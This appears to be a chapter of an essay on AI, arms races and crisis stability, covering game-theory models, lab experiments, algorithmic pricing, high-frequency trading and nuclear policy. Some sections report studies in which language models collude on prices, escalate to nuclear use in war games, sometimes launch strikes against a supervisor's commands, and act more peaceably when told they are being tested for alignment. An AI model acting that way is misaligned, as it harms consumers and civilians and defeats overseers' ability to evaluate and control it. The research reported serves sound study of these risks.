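| Hazard | Stable behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Racing pays each firm more than pacing, even when both race |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | Racing is the best answer to a rival that always races, but both firms prefer pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Slowing down pays even against a rival that races |

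When the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and the same cutoffs apply. The middle range resembles the coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last. In the low range the firms race willingly, but racing may still be bad for others. These firms lose only their own future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted social losses too.

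These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress at once. AI companies develop models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L before a new model becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead if the rival then races too. Below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last however short the lag is, while above the upper cutoff it can last with any lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing can last only if L is no longer than a limit L*, the lag at which a firm does equally well by pacing or by secretly racing.

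When α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and the hazard is constant at 0.75, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the case falls in the middle range. Pacing is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] = 1/2.5 = 0.4 times a firm's starting profit.

For a firm that breaks out, profit grows at α − βg = 1.5 while the rival still paces. Discounting and the hazard together subtract 3.75, so the present value of each further moment's profit shrinks at a rate of 2.25. Once the rival races as well, profit grows at only α − β = 1, and the value shrinks at 2.75. The breakout is therefore worth

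B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.25L))/2.25 + e^(−2.25L)/2.75.

Setting this equal to 0.4 gives e^(−2.25L) = 0.55, so L* is about 0.27. The result has the same form as the simpler lag condition. A breakout that nobody ever answers is worth 1/2.25 = 0.444, restraint is worth 0.4, and racing from the start is worth 1/2.75 = 0.364, so L* = ln[(0.444 − 0.364)/(0.444 − 0.4)]/2.25.

The limit is very sensitive to how dangerous racing is:

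| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 | Any lag |

The length of the model's time unit depends on firms' annual discount rate. If they discount at 100% a year, as in the earlier example, r = 3 means that one unit is three years and a lag of 0.27 is nearly ten months.

The speed of development matters as much as the lag. If AI doubled the firms' racing speed while safety research and the hazard stayed the same, the lower cutoff would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. The hazard of 0.75 would then be in the low range, and the firms could not sustain pacing even with an immediate response. If safety research sped up instead, from g = 0.5 to 0.7, the upper cutoff would fall to 0.6, below the hazard, and the firms could sustain pacing at any lag.

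Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing their progress before release, for example by having an outside evaluator such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) work inside the company. Another of their papers, *Racing to Ruin*, examines the speed of monitoring. A short monitoring lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. The paper's parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured where the real hazard lies relative to the cutoffs.

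### The prisoner's dilemma in continuous time

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) directly tested the link between quick responses and restraint in the laboratory. Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 60 seconds at a time, with a new partner each time. When both players cooperated, each earned 10 points per minute. When only one defected, the defector earned points at a rate of 14 or 18 per minute, depending on the version of the game, and the cooperator earned nothing. When both defected, each earned 4 or 8 per minute, again depending on the version.

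In some sessions players could switch at any moment and saw the other's choice immediately. In others the minute had eight parts, and players learned the other's choice only at the end of each part. In the remaining sessions they learned it when the minute was over. The median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation was:

| When players could respond | All payoffs | Easiest (x = 14, y = 4) | Hardest (x = 18, y = 8) |
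|---|---|---|---|
| At any moment | 89% | 93% | 81% |
| Every 7.5 seconds | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Standard theory predicts no cooperation in any of these sessions. Both players know when the game ends, so each should defect just before the end, or earlier to pre-empt the other, and so on back to the start. That hardly happened in the continuous sessions, where most pairs cooperated until the last few seconds. The median player answered a defection in 0.6 seconds.

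Friedman and Oprea attribute this to how little a player can lose by cooperating to the end. Compared with perfectly timed defection, the loss is at most (x + y − 10)τ, where τ is the response time as a share of the minute. With the hardest payoffs, that is 0.16 points out of a possible 10 when the response time is 1% of the minute, and 2 points when players can respond only every 7.5 seconds. If players don't bother to defect for a fraction of a point, the reasoning that should unravel cooperation doesn't begin.

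Their model predicts that the share of time in cooperation is 1 − √2·xτ/(10 − y). They derived this formula after seeing the first results, so they tested it in new sessions, with x = 18, y = 4 and each minute divided into two to 60 parts. The formula predicts no cooperation with four parts or fewer, 47% with eight and 93% with 60. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the lag shortened, close to the prediction. This is good evidence that response time caused the change, since the payoffs and the length of the game stayed the same.

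Fast responses also let players end a conflict while risking little money. The computer chose the starting positions at random, so three-quarters of the pairs did not begin in mutual cooperation. Of those pairs, 95% reached it at some point, typically within three seconds. The first player to switch to cooperation risked less than one cent in nearly every case, because they could easily switch back if their partner did not follow.

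That is also where the comparison with states is weakest. A state that stops a weapons programme for a month cannot recover the lost time by restarting it, and a rival that kept working may keep its lead. The comparison is also limited because the students saw each other's choices perfectly.

### Pricing algorithms: restraint at the customer's expense

Markets provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Two petrol stations on the same road both do well if both keep prices high, but each can win customers by cutting its price. Restraint here means keeping prices high, and the race is a price war. Such restraint would be a success between rival states, but between sellers it harms consumers and is a problem for competition authorities. Friedman and Oprea give the example of ATPCO, a computerised system that from the early 1990s let American airlines adjust their fares quickly and watch each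 other's. According to the US Department of Justice, it helped them keep prices high, at a cost to consumers of up to $2 billion.

Automatic pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the stations' margins changed. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, most of which came around the time the software spread. Stations that choose to adopt may differ from others in ways that affect their margins, so they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

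Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. If the software merely helped stations judge demand or save labour, isolated stations should have gained too. An early version of their study found that in markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did.

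This pattern fits the lag condition, since each station gains less from a price cut when the other can respond quickly. It does not prove that speed was the cause. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss another route to high prices, a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which stations are linked through a shared software supplier. Two stations with the same supplier might then charge similar prices without reacting to each other.

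### When only one side is fast

Rivals often respond at different speeds. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, documented that some large online retailers update prices once a week, while others do so several times an hour. In their model, such differences raise prices even if the firms do not collude.

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, go further and show that one fast firm can force its rival to keep prices high. The rival in their main model cares only about profit until its own next price change. Suppose it sets prices every Monday and earns 10 a day at the high price. If it undercuts the fast firm it earns 16 a day, and once the fast firm has undercut it in turn, 4 a day. (These figures are invented.)

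| Slow firm's choice | Response after | Profit for the week |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the high price | – | 7 × 10 = 70 |
| Cut the price | 7 days | 7 × 16 = 112 |
| Cut the price | 1 day | 16 + 6 × 4 = 40 |

The slow firm keeps its price high if the response comes within three and a half days. It does this without considering anything after Sunday, so this kind of restraint doesn't require patience or goodwill.

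But nothing in the table stops the fast firm from cutting its price on Monday afternoon and enjoying the gain for almost a week. In Brown and MacKay's model, it holds back because it has committed to an algorithm that it can change only occasionally. The fast firm can then earn more than its share of what the two would make by colluding, and consumers can end up worse off than under collusion. Brown and MacKay also cite a study by Byrne and colleagues, which found that unequal pricing speeds raise prices. It examined a petrol retailer that a legal settlement prevented from monitoring and responding to rivals' prices quickly.

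When one state can respond faster than another, its speed is enough to restrain the slower state, but the faster state needs some other reason to hold back. If AI shortens state A's response time but not state B's, B becomes easier to deter and less able to deter A. B may then refuse a deal it would have accepted when both were slow.

### Language models as sellers

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) showed that language models told to set prices in a simulated market could also keep them above the competitive level. Their responses to rivals' past prices were consistent with reward and punishment, and their written reasoning mentioned avoiding price wars. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), one of the 2024 study's main questions was whether high prices would emerge without anyone instructing the models to collude.

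Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that prices depend heavily on how people deploy the models. Competition in their main market is harsh because the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Prices stayed high when each model set one price every period and saw a full record of recent prices, including its rival's, but fell towards cost when each model chose a mix of prices only once every 25 periods, using a summary of its own profits.

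The two set-ups differ in response time, but also in what the models saw and had to produce, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of speed. Speed alone is also not enough to produce restraint. Bichler and colleagues also tested standard learning algorithms, which can adjust their prices every period. Prices ended up close to cost in 20 of 21 pairings without UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has tried less. The standard algorithms learn from past profits, whereas a language model may pass up a profitable price cut because its reasoning includes how the rival will respond later.

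A quick response restrains a rival only if the rival expects it or has learned from experience what follows a breakout. States have fewer chances than sellers to learn this way, because a price war costs a seller a week's profit, while an arms race may take decades.

### Why faster reactions can destroy cooperation

The discussion so far has assumed that each side can tell what the other has done. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) examines cases where the evidence is noisy. It compares the effects of a lower interest rate, a shorter period for which players must stick to an action, and a shorter delay before information reaches them. These three changes have the same effect if players see each other's actions perfectly, but not if the evidence is noisy, when the ability to act more often can make cooperation harder.

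The reason is false alarms. Suppose A watches electricity use at B's research site, where a month of cheating would raise the monthly total by two standard deviations (twice its typical random variation). If a month's total is more than one standard deviation above normal, A assumes B cheated and goes back to racing. This test catches 84% of cheating months and raises a false alarm in 16% of honest months.

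Now A switches to a separate test every day. Random ups and downs partly cancel over a month, but in a single day they swamp the effect of cheating, which is only 0.37 standard deviations. A can choose a strict daily test or a lenient one, but either is worse than the monthly test:

| Test | Catches a month of cheating | False alarm in an honest month |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 84% | 16% |
| Daily, strict enough to keep false alarms at 16% | 37% | 16% |
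| Daily, lenient enough to keep detection at 84% | 84% | 56% |

Collecting readings daily but judging them only at the end of the month fails as a remedy if both sides can change their behaviour every day. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* explains why. After three quiet weeks, B can cheat in the fourth with little risk of failing the monthly test. If those weeks look suspicious instead, each side hopes the other will cut back enough to avoid a race. Both sides anticipate this, so they cheat more from the beginning.

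Acting more often still has the advantage that each act of cheating pays for a shorter time. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that this advantage wins when periods are long and the false alarms win when they are very short, so cooperation does best somewhere in between. In the limit, two firms selling the same product cannot collude at all if three conditions hold:

- noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events;
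- the firms can respond to it quickly;
- the information depends only on their total output, so it does not identify who cheated.

A real cartel of companies producing lysine, an amino acid, ran into this problem. They first tried to collude by setting a target price. When the price fell below the target, European executives blamed the American firm ADM. ADM was overproducing, but they could not prove it from the price. The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's sales every month, and a company that sold too much had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. Monthly totals averaged out the noise, and because each company's sales were listed separately, the cartel could tell which one was cheating.

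Rival states usually meet these conditions only in part. A satellite photograph of a Russian missile site is evidence about Russia alone, and a weapons test is a sudden event. Pearce and colleagues' model suggests that sudden events help most when they are signs of cheating. If they are signs of good behaviour, their absence on any one day provides almost no information, and cooperation breaks down when players act frequently. The impossibility result therefore does not apply directly to arms control, but false alarms are still a problem wherever a government has to judge a rival's conduct from small and ambiguous changes.

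### Testing the false-alarm problem

The laboratory evidence for this objection is weaker than the evidence that fast responses help when both sides can see each other's actions clearly. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had 96 people at Tilburg University play in pairs as competing producers. Each chose to make three units (cooperation) or four, and saw only a market price with random shocks. Depending on the session, players could change their output every period, every two periods or every three. Under the experiment's parameters, cooperation could in theory last only when players could change output every two periods.

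Overall cooperation rates were 25%, 25% and 21%, and did not differ significantly. In the early games, cooperation was highest when players could change output every period. It then declined with experience in the fastest and slowest sessions but not in the middle ones. By the last two games, cooperation was highest in the middle sessions, as the theory predicts, though not significantly higher than in the fastest.

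*Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019) reports a clearer result. Cooperation was low at every speed when players could not communicate, and more common at every speed when they could, significantly so at the middle speed. Noise therefore seems to remove most of the very large benefit of speed found in Friedman and Oprea's experiment, but it is harder to show that very fast reactions do extra harm. The two experiments used different games, so the contrast is only suggestive.

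Bigoni and colleagues suggest that international agreements may also work best with an intermediate speed of response. The electricity example shows how narrow the workable range can be. If A waits three months before judging B, cheating throughout that period would raise the three-month total by about 3.5 standard deviations. With a cutoff halfway between the totals expected with and without cheating, A catches 96% of such cheating and has a 4% chance of a false alarm each quarter. Over a year, an honest B would face a 16% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 87% under the monthly test.

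When an unanswered breakout gave B 5 a year, restraint could survive a delay of up to 8.3 months in A's response, so a review every quarter was easily frequent enough. If AI raises that gain to 9, the limit falls to three and a half months. B could start cheating just after a review, which would leave A about two weeks after the next one to decide and act. If A needs longer, it has to review more often and accept more false alarms, unless it can find a less noisy indicator.

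## Response time: when speed makes conflict more likely

Being able to respond quickly encourages restraint when a rival's move would be slow and leave the other side able to respond, as a secret build-up usually would. But an attack may destroy the forces needed to respond, so in a crisis each side may want to use its speed to attack first. The tools that discourage a breakout in peacetime can then make war more likely.

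### Crisis stability and the fear of surprise attack

A confrontation has crisis stability if neither side gains by striking first. That depends largely on how much a first strike can destroy. On 5 June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a single morning. When both sides park their aircraft on open airfields, each has so much to gain by attacking first that a crisis is unstable even if both governments would prefer peace. Missile submarines at sea make a crisis more stable, because an attacker that cannot find them gains little by hurrying and their owner can wait.

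In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" can turn an unstable crisis into a war that neither side wants. In his example, a householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

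Suppose state A loses 100 if B strikes first, 40 if A strikes first, and nothing if there is peace. If A thinks the probability that B is about to strike is q, A loses 100q on average by waiting, so it does better by striking when q is above 40%. A believes there is a 20% chance that B has already decided on war, which is not enough to justify striking. But A also thinks that if B has not, there is a 30% chance that it will strike out of fear of A. That brings q to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%, so A attacks. More than half of that 44% comes from the chance that B strikes out of fear.

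If most of A's forces would survive a surprise attack, striking first might reduce A's losses in a war only from 100 to 95. A would then have to be 95% sure that an attack was coming before striking made sense, and 44% would be far too low.

### How AI could shorten a crisis

The case that AI threatens crisis stability rests on three claims:

1. AI shortens the time an attack needs.
2. Leaders then have less time to check a warning.
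3. Leaders who cannot check a warning either hand the decision to machines or strike before they are sure.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to build advanced AI would speed up military automation, leave less time for decisions in a nuclear crisis, and raise the prospect that governments delegate launch decisions. Each claim is partly true, but none holds for every kind of attack.

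AI shortens the preparation of conventional attacks, as Maven's target lists did in Iran, but it doesn't shorten missile flight times. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes. A government can also spend months planning a surprise nuclear attack, so faster staff work gains it little. The claim that speed makes conflict more likely is more convincing for cyberattacks and conventional strikes on radars, command posts and missile bases, because shorter preparation leaves fewer signs for the other side to notice. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He counts an Indian strike in the 2025 war with Pakistan as an attack of this kind.

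On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more than the five missiles on his screen. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, sets this standard example of a warning that needed checking against a more optimistic view, that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks by processing huge amounts of sensor data quickly. AI could also give leaders more time. If missiles will land in 25 minutes and staff need ten to assess the warning, the leader has 15 minutes left. Using AI to cut the assessment to four minutes would leave 21.

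More accurate warnings can still be dangerous if they change how leaders behave. Suppose that in a tense month the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the months without one. When the sensor sounds an alarm, there is only a 9% chance that an attack is under way. A government that acts once the chance passes 40% will wait for a second, independent sensor to confirm the alarm. If the second sensor is as good as the first, both will give a false alarm in about one month in 10,000, and the government will act on it.

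Now AI cuts the first sensor's false alarms tenfold, to one month in 1,000. An alarm from it alone means a 50% chance of attack, so the government no longer waits for the second sensor. Despite the better sensor, its risk of striking back at a non-existent attack rises tenfold. If it had kept its rule of two sensors, the risk would have fallen to one in 100,000. Kimball worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment, which would push leaders further towards acting on a single alarm.

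Some governments have prepared to delegate the decision to retaliate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system, known as the dead hand, that was meant to strike back if a first strike killed the leadership, though by most accounts it still needed a small crew in a bunker to launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats it as a precedent for automation and suggests that weaker states losing ground might want something similar. But the dead hand also reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on an uncertain warning, since they could expect retaliation even if they were killed. Delegation can therefore make leaders less hasty, but the system may misfire.

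A government may also delegate for reasons other than saving time. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats are more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concedes that delegation might produce more rational decisions, but also cites James Johnson's objection, in *AI and the Bomb*, that an AI that assumed a rational opponent in the Cuban missile crisis might have made mistakes which American and Soviet officials avoided.

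The best objection to this argument is that states with survivable forces don't need to hurry. A president whose submarines can retaliate next week has time to investigate a warning. This applies to the United States, Russia and increasingly China, but much less to a state with a few missiles at known sites. Even in states with survivable forces, the weapons are better protected than the leaders and communications needed to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that AI-based intelligence may make it much easier to locate missiles and submarines. If it did, more states would again have reason to act quickly, before their forces could be destroyed.

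### High-frequency trading, the best-measured race in speed

There have been too few nuclear crises to measure how speed affects them. Financial markets provide more evidence, because traders have competed on speed for more than twenty years and nearly every move has been recorded.

A typical contest involves two assets that should have the same value, such as a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index in Chicago and a fund that holds the same shares. When the futures price jumps, the fund's price takes a moment to follow. The first trader to buy the fund at the old price makes a nearly certain profit, at the expense of whoever was slow to withdraw the offer.

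Budish, Cramton and Shim measured these arbitrage opportunities in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013). Their median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Their profitability stayed the same, because the profit depends on how far the price moves, not on how long the gap lasts, and some firm is always first to take it. So a firm gains from faster cables only until its rivals buy them too, but it loses its share of the profit if it doesn't buy them.

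In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured how often high-speed traders race each other and how much money is at stake. Ordinary market data omit orders that fail, so the researchers used nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015 that included failed attempts to trade or to cancel an offer. An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and races made up about 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Each race was worth only about £2 on average, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total for the world's share markets at about $5 billion a year. In about 4% of races, the order that arrived second won because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

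Fast trading has also produced an unintended crisis. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. The two US market regulators traced this flash crash to a fund that was selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, through a program that took no account of price or time. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and then began selling them back and forth to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

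Within weeks the regulators introduced circuit breakers that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. They later replaced these with bands that prevent trades too far from recent prices. They also tightened the rules for the whole market, so that a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020.

Evidence from financial markets supports two of the fears about competition between states. Acting first can remain just as valuable when the window for doing so shrinks, so rivals can spend heavily on speed and end up no better off. Fast systems that react to each other can also turn an ordinary trading order into a crisis before anyone understands it.

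But the pressure to go first is probably weaker between nuclear states than between traders. A trader who loses a race gets nothing, whereas a nuclear state that is struck first can still retaliate if its forces survive. Trading firms also race hundreds of times a day and learn quickly, while serious crises between nuclear powers may be decades apart. In other respects, states are worse off. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, and after the flash crash the American exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No authority can stop two states this way, and neither state can undo a missile strike.

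### What language models do in simulated crises

If leaders delegate decisions to AI because they are short of time, the outcome depends on how the AI behaves. Researchers have tested this behavior by putting language models in charge of imaginary states.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer models,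 some of which launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands.

Users can change this behaviour substantially. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used one small model to repeat part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before it acted reduced the average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random reduced it by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. That is too optimistic as a general conclusion, because an instruction to be firm might increase escalation just as much.

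Payne's more recent experiment is the most relevant to time pressure. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time. Occasionally an accident replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had chosen the action knew it was an accident.

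At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options involving a concession. When one of them took a nuclear-level step, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned lesser nuclear moves by GPT-5.2 into full war twice.

In 12 of the games, the scenario set a deadline. The change in GPT-5.2 was dramatic:

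| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median highest escalation (450 = tactical use, 1,000 = full nuclear war) | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Games it won | 0% | 75% |

Claude, by contrast, won every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but only a third of its games when there was one. Its escalation usually peaked at about 850 in both cases.

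The deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival, so the scenarios may explain some of the change. The deadlines also marked the turn on which a losing side would be permanently defeated, but they did not give the models less time to think. The result is therefore evidence about closing windows of opportunity, but it does not show how well a model or a president judges a warning in five minutes.

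Other tests find much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios by international relations experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers. The models threatened or used them in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Part of the gap with Payne's result arises because the benchmark counts answers, while Payne counts games. If a side had an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision, a game with 30 decisions would have a 45% chance of nuclear use. The rest of the gap may come from Payne's set-up, in which the models played to win and had to deal with an opponent's threats from one turn to the next.

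Jensen and colleagues' findings on consistency are more troubling than the averages for anyone thinking of delegating a decision. They asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of the crisis questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Greater consistency also did not guarantee restraint. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, although it also chose not to escalate at all more often than any other model.

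*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) casts doubt on all such averages. Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3, with every model scoring lower, when he added a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 models, but after the addition civilian casualties were the most important for 12. If a prompt contains signs of a test, a model may therefore look more peaceful than it would be in use.

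### Trust between models, and a comparison with experts

Reciprocal fear is a problem of trust, which *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly. The study turned entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories with the structure of simple games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Each of 15 models played both sides, with no communication between the two sides, and succeeded if the outcome gave them the highest total payoff.

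The models succeeded in 61% of cases overall. They succeeded in 57% of stag hunts, where restraint depends on trust, 47% of prisoner's dilemmas, and 77% of games of Chicken, where a collision is the worst outcome for both players. Results varied widely between models, with Claude 4.5 Opus cooperating in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. When the models saw only the payoffs, without a story, they usually defected.

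Each game consists of a single move, and GPT-5.1 wrote the stories. The models also played against copies of themselves, which makes agreement easier. When different models played each other, results were on average 6 percentage points worse. A real crisis between two states that use different systems would look more like the games between different models.

These studies provide little evidence on whether people would do better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams. The experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, in which an AI weapon misfired and killed Chinese sailors. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine.

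The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This comparison is now old, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to compare with their newer models. It is also unknown whether experts asked the same nuclear question five times would agree with themselves more than 43% of the time.

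The experiments show that a model's choice can change with the wording, the country it advises, or from one run to the next. A government that delegated a launch decision to a model would therefore have trouble predicting its own behaviour, and its rival would have even more trouble predicting it. The experiments don't show that current models are more aggressive than leaders would be.

### Deliberate delay

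If speed makes conflict more likely, governments can deliberately slow decisions down. The simplest way is to require that a person approve any use of nuclear weapons. The United States and China both officially support this, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should keep control of the decision. Congress then included a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some such commitment.

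The two countries' other policies leave that person different amounts of time. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first. The United States keeps that option open, and its land-based missiles can launch within minutes of an order.

Human approval is a real delay only if the person has time and independent information. A leader with six minutes and no other source of information may simply approve the one recommendation available. Rivera and colleagues argue more generally that people may come to rely on AI advisers so much that the advisers are effectively in charge. Kimball calls human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. He proposes moving away from plans for prompt retaliation and adding automated firebreaks to command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use.

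A firebreak, like a circuit breaker, stops a process that has already gone wrong. Budish and colleagues proposed a more ambitious change to markets, in which an exchange would collect orders for a short interval and execute them together at a single price instead of handling them one at a time. A trader who is a millionth of a second faster would then gain nothing. Budish and colleagues expect this to make small flash crashes less likely. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the speed races would reduce investors' trading costs, measured by the cost of liquidity, by 17%.

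Between states, the nearest equivalent is to make a head start worthless, for example by dispersing forces or storing warheads away from their missiles. A well-known weakness of storage is that it replaces the race to strike with a race to reassemble. Suppose A needs 24 hours to put its warheads back and B needs 12. In a crisis, each will worry that the other has started, and A has a reason to begin at the first sign of trouble because it is slower. Storage is still an improvement if A always has some weapons safe at sea, because A can then let B finish first without losing its ability to retaliate.

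Hotlines let governments use the time that delay creates to talk to each other. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct link in 1963. A link is useful only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

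Leaving such conversations to AI systems could make matters worse. When Cobben and colleagues let models exchange messages before a game of Chicken, collisions rose from 6% to 26%, because a model that expected the other to swerve often drove straight. With binding contracts, the collision rate was 38%. Across all the games, a trusted mediator who advised both sides privately helped most, raising the success rate by 31 percentage points. However, hostile states may struggle to find a mediator they both trust.

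States could also agree in advance to pause after certain incidents. If two drones collided over a disputed strait, both sides might keep their forces in place for 24 hours while they worked out what had happened. The pause would help if the collision was an accident and neither side was ready to attack. It would be dangerous if one side could use the day to prepare a strike while the other kept its aircraft on open airfields. A useful agreement would therefore delay the use of force but leave each side free to disperse its forces. It would also let both sides keep watching each other without delay, since fast and accurate warning gives leaders more time to work out what happened.

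## Visibility: what AI reveals and what it hides

Visibility is what a state can learn about a rival's moves without the rival's consent, whether from satellites, intercepted signals, spies, purchased data or published research. Inspections that the rival has agreed to count as verification. AI makes monitoring cheaper, and a missile base is easier to find than it used to be. But AI also moves some important work into places and forms that are hard to see, so a new algorithm may be harder to find than before.

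### Capability, activity and intent

Suppose A watches a port in B and counts twelve landing ships. The count shows B's capability, meaning what B could do. A week later, pictures show trucks loading the ships with fuel and ammunition, which is activity. A can't tell from the pictures what B intends, such as whether it is preparing an exercise or an invasion. In early 2022, commercial satellite images showed Russian forces gathering around Ukraine, but several governments still doubted that Russia would invade.

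AI helps most with counting objects and noticing changes, because people can check the results against known examples. Intent has to be inferred from past behaviour and from what leaders say to each other. Pruet and colleagues report that AI has become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. Matching experts is a modest standard for rare decisions such as a surprise attack, which experts have often missed.

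A government can become more afraid when it sees more of a rival's capabilities without understanding the rival's intent. If A used to know of six of B's landing ships and now finds twelve, it may prepare for an invasion that B never planned.

### The falling cost of looking

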